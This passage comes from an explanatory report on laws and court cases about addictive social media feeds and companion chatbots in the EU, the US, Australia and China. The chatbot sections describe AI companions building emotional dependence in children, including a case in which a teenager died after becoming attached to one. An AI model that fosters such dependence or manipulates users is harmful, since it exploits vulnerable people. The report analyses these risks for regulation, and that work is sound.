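| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Services with personalised feeds for minors | State attorney general | Signed in 2024, starts 180 days after final rules |
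| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured users, by suing | In force since January |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Providers of AI that offers emotional interaction | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | In force since July |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and business users of AI systems | National authorities | In force since February 2025 |

### A choice of feed

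The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. This version doesn't have to be chronological. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for not complying.

Being able to choose a feed is much less useful if the app doesn't save the choice. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the feed they had chosen. Until then, the apps had switched back to the profiled feed when people reopened them.

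Australia's law, passed on 25 November 2026, deals with this problem more directly. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want a following-only or an algorithmic feed by default (Channel 4 News, *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, 2026). Platforms must also keep the setting for switching feeds easy to find (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). Companies that break the law face fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and individuals and groups can sue them. For a company with revenue of US$200 billion, 5% would be US$10 billion, while the fixed sum is about US$72 million.

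The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal Australia's online safety law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (McGuirk, 2026).

Few people may choose the quieter feed. When researchers surveyed more than 6,000 people across six countries in 2025, just a fifth said they would turn personalised recommendations off, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). How the platform offers the choice could therefore matter more than whether it exists. Take 100 users, of whom 20 would prefer a following-only feed, and suppose that half of all people never change a setting:

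| How the platform offers the choice | Users with a following-only feed | Users without the feed they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised unless they change it | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone has to choose | 20 | 0 |
| Following-only unless they change it | 60 | 40 |

On these invented numbers, asking everyone is the best way to respect what people say they want. A default of no personalisation would cut exposure far more, but mostly among people who didn't ask for that. Someone who thinks many users misjudge their own interests may still prefer the default.

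The Australian group Teach Us Consent, which campaigned for the new law, is now asking Britain to make recommendation algorithms opt-in. It commissioned a poll of 1,966 UK adults, in which 90% were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. Because the question was about children, the poll doesn't show how many adults would opt out themselves. The UK government told Channel 4 News that it was already bringing in a social media ban for under-16s, which would not help adults.

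Platforms reply that their algorithms protect people. One company told the programme that its automated system detects and removes more than 90% of hate speech, self-harm material and graphic violence before anyone sees or reports it. But removing prohibited posts is separate from ranking the rest, and a platform can still do it for users with a following-only feed. Another company claims that its recommendations favour authoritative sources on news and health. This is a better argument for ranking, and it is consistent with the Facebook trial in which a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources.

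### The case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do either for infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

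The Commission also considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss, and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. Research on limits and reminders supports the criticism of tools that people can dismiss, but there is less evidence for the remedies because hardly any published trials have tested removing infinite scroll on its own.

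*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" in November. None of these findings is a final decision. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The largest possible fine is 6% of the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

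### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The case against TikTok depends on a general duty to manage risk, so the Commission has to show that each design is risky and that the company's response was inadequate. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and a separate one on children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

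The Digital Fairness Act would apply to any business targeting EU consumers, wherever it is based. Services would have to let adults turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be expected to encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, certain AI interactions and streaks that reward daily use.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). EU consumer law restricts practices that distort such decisions, which people usually think of as decisions to buy something. Under this definition, a free app could break the law by unfairly getting someone to stay for another hour.

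A breach of the new rules would automatically count as unfair, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, which is a short time to redesign so many websites and apps, according to the blog.

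The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

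That figure comes from people who had already chosen to take part and favoured regulation, so it is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Domínguez de Olazábal's point about implementation is stronger. Companies made cookie consent hard to navigate, and the annoyance became an argument against privacy law. The same could happen with off switches if every app has a dozen of them. She also warns that a company might defend a manipulative feature by pointing out that users can switch it off.

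The Commission estimates that the whole proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 for each of about 450 million people. The estimate also covers subscriptions, games and other practices, so it doesn't measure the harm from addictive feeds alone.

### Feeds for minors in California and New York

California's SB 976 bars companies from using under-18s' personal data to recommend posts to them unless a parent consents. Minors can still use search and see posts from accounts they follow. New York's law has a similar rule and restricts notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. It can't take effect until the attorney general finishes the detailed rules. She published a draft in September 2025.

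The main legal objection in the US is that feeds are speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a part of the California law about displaying likes but left most of the rest in place. Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own challenges. In August 2026 a judge refused to block the law, describing minors' personalised feeds as a "mirror" of their own interests, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. The companies appealed, and in September they urged the appeals court to stop enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

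The dispute is about whether a feed expresses the platform's choices or its users'. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that a platform is exercising free expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show, but it left open whether this is also true when an algorithm responds only to how users behave. The judge's comparison of personalised feeds to a mirror suggests that they belong in the category the Court left open.

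Real feeds fit each description only partly, because they respond to users' behaviour but people at the company decide how much each reaction counts. In X's August 2026 code, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted posts that conflicted somewhat with users' values, which a feed that only reflected its users would not do. This evidence could help the companies in court because it makes ranking look more like an editorial choice, but it also weakens their claim that they merely give people what they want.

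The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that California's law violates young people's own right to receive recommended posts from other users (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). A teenager who doesn't yet know which accounts to follow can't easily replace recommendations with a search. California can reply that the law removes no posts and that a parent can restore the personalised feed, but this reply is weakest for teenagers whose parents disapprove of what they want to read.

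The closest experimental evidence comes from adults. In the 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram, people with a chronological feed spent less time on each app but more on others. A law covering every app would leave people fewer alternatives, so it might reduce their total time on apps by more than the trial did.

### Lawsuits and internal research

American families, school districts and states have also sued platforms over their design. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs focus on features the companies built. In one group of federal cases, Meta tried to appeal before trial. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the appeals court said it had no jurisdiction at that stage, and that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued.

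In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety, but that case mainly concerned the sexual exploitation of children.

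The Los Angeles verdict is weak evidence about the average user. Under California law, jurors decide whether a company's negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, and they rely on testimony about her life. They could be right about her even if the apps don't harm most users, or wrong about her even if the apps do, since a jury can't observe how she would have fared without them.

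The lawsuits have also revealed internal research. In a 2020 study that Meta called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. In a filing made public in November 2025, the school districts' lawyers said Meta ended the project and buried the results. Meta said the method was flawed because people who expected to feel better did. Expectation is a real problem in deactivation experiments, and the later published trial by Allcott and colleagues found only a small gain. Meta could still have published its results and explained its doubts about them.

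Documents in Kentucky's case against TikTok describe the company's test of a prompt that appears after teenagers reach a daily limit. Average use fell from 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day, or 1.4%. The documents also list public trust, measured through media coverage, among the tool's goals. TikTok said the state had quoted its documents misleadingly. The Los Angeles jury heard about Project MYST, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found little association between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use. Parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling, so this result doesn't establish that supervision fails.

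Plaintiffs choose which documents to submit to a court, so these findings are not a representative sample of what the companies know. But the findings do show that the companies can run tests that outsiders can't.

### Duties on chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must:

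- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors

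People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services, but these counts won't measure whether anyone got help.

A rule about continuous use can miss a habit that builds up over weeks. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for 50 minutes every evening spends almost six hours a week with it but never triggers the three-hour reminder. An early version of the bill would have barred rewards at unpredictable intervals, which are more relevant to why people come back, but legislators removed that provision.

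China's measures go further. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a human to take over when a user talked about suicide. It also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene in extreme cases. The government issued the final measures in April 2026. Checking for dependence can address gradual changes in users, but it requires companies to monitor people's most private conversations.

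The proposed EU KIDS Act would cover both general and companion chatbots if minors can use them. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", as Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message appears harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion. Australia's new law also bars chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children.

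These rules require a prediction that is hard to make. Kirk and colleagues needed a month and about 2,000 adults to find signs of dependence on a friendlier chatbot. A provider could run a similar trial before release, but deliberately exposing children to a chatbot that might make them dependent would be hard to justify. Small companies would also be exempt from monitoring the effects after release.

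The KIDS Act would generally stop a chatbot from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it, such as when a child mentioned suicide the night before. The evidence for this ban is weak, since memory made little difference to attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. How warmly the chatbot talked mattered more, and Roeingh points out that the proposal doesn't expressly address the training that makes chatbots talk this way.

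A Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a companion chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on what caused the boy's death.

### Slow influence and the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It applies to AI systems generally, so it could cover a feed's recommender as well as a chatbot. To show a breach of its main rule on manipulation, an authority has to establish four things:

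1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distorted someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This can be the aim or just the effect.
3. The person took a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A separate rule bans exploiting people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require a deceptive technique, but the exploitation must still materially change behaviour and be at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

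Slow influence could fail at several of these steps. Ranking videos by predicted watch time may not involve deception. In the earlier toy case, a feed strengthened a person's taste for true-crime videos only slightly each day but transformed it within a month. No single day's change looks like an appreciable impairment, and the person may never make a single decision that an authority could identify. Under the Act's preamble, significant harm includes harm that accumulates over time, which helps with the fourth step but not with the others.

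Proving what someone would otherwise have done is hardest when effects are small. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 users would make some harmful decision anyway, and that a chatbot raises this to 120 without preventing anyone else from making it. With 10 million users, the chatbot would harm an extra 20,000 people. But for any one of the 120, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is only 20 in 120, or one in six. A court that asks whether the chatbot was more likely than not responsible would reject every claim. The chatbot would have to double the number of harmful decisions for a typical claim to reach even odds.

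An authority may be able to avoid this problem by relying on what is reasonably likely across all users, though it would still need a good trial to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%. Among the other EU laws, the Digital Services Act avoids the problem by requiring companies to examine risks before anyone proves harm to a particular person, and the Digital Fairness Act would do so by regulating listed features whatever their effect on one user. These approaches can deal with influences that add up, but they sometimes restrict harmless designs.

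### Age checks, useful personalisation and weak evidence

To apply laws for minors, companies need to know which users are minors. Until January 2027, SB 976 requires companies to act only on what they actually know about a user's age. From then on, they must make a reasonable effort to find out. Age checks also affect adults. If an age estimate wrongly classes 2% of adults as minors, a platform with 100 million adult users would restrict two million adults or ask them to prove their age. Some people will refuse to hand over an identity document, especially if they use the service to discuss something private.

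One reply is to give everyone the same protection, as Australia's feed choice does, so that no age check is needed for that purpose. This doesn't work for rules that adults wouldn't tolerate, such as needing someone else's permission for a personalised feed.

Removing personalisation also takes away something people value. In the TikTok experiments, participants enjoyed their feed less when it was less personalised, and someone with a rare illness may depend on recommendations to find others who have it. This is a good argument against banning personalised feeds for adults, but a weak one against letting people turn them off if they can turn them back on. It applies more strongly to teenagers in California, who need a parent's consent to have a personalised feed.

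Critics can also point out that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no detectable effect of re-ranking on wellbeing, and that chatbot trials have mostly found small average effects. McGuirk reports US Ambassador David Brat's objection that Australia's law relies on "vaguely defined" harms and that large fines will push platforms to censor lawful speech. The risk of censorship is real for duties about harmful content, because deleting a doubtful post is cheaper than defending it. It is much smaller for a rule about autoplay, which a company can obey without judging any post.

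Supporters can reply that small average effects don't rule out serious harm to a few people, and that companies hold most of the data needed to find out. Legislators could also use the laws to get better evidence. Australia's platforms have to ask every existing user which feed they want. If the regulator had them ask users in random order over six months, researchers could compare changes in time use, sleep and mood between people who had already been asked and people still waiting. The comparison would cost little, but it has to be planned before the law starts, because it becomes impossible once everyone has been asked.
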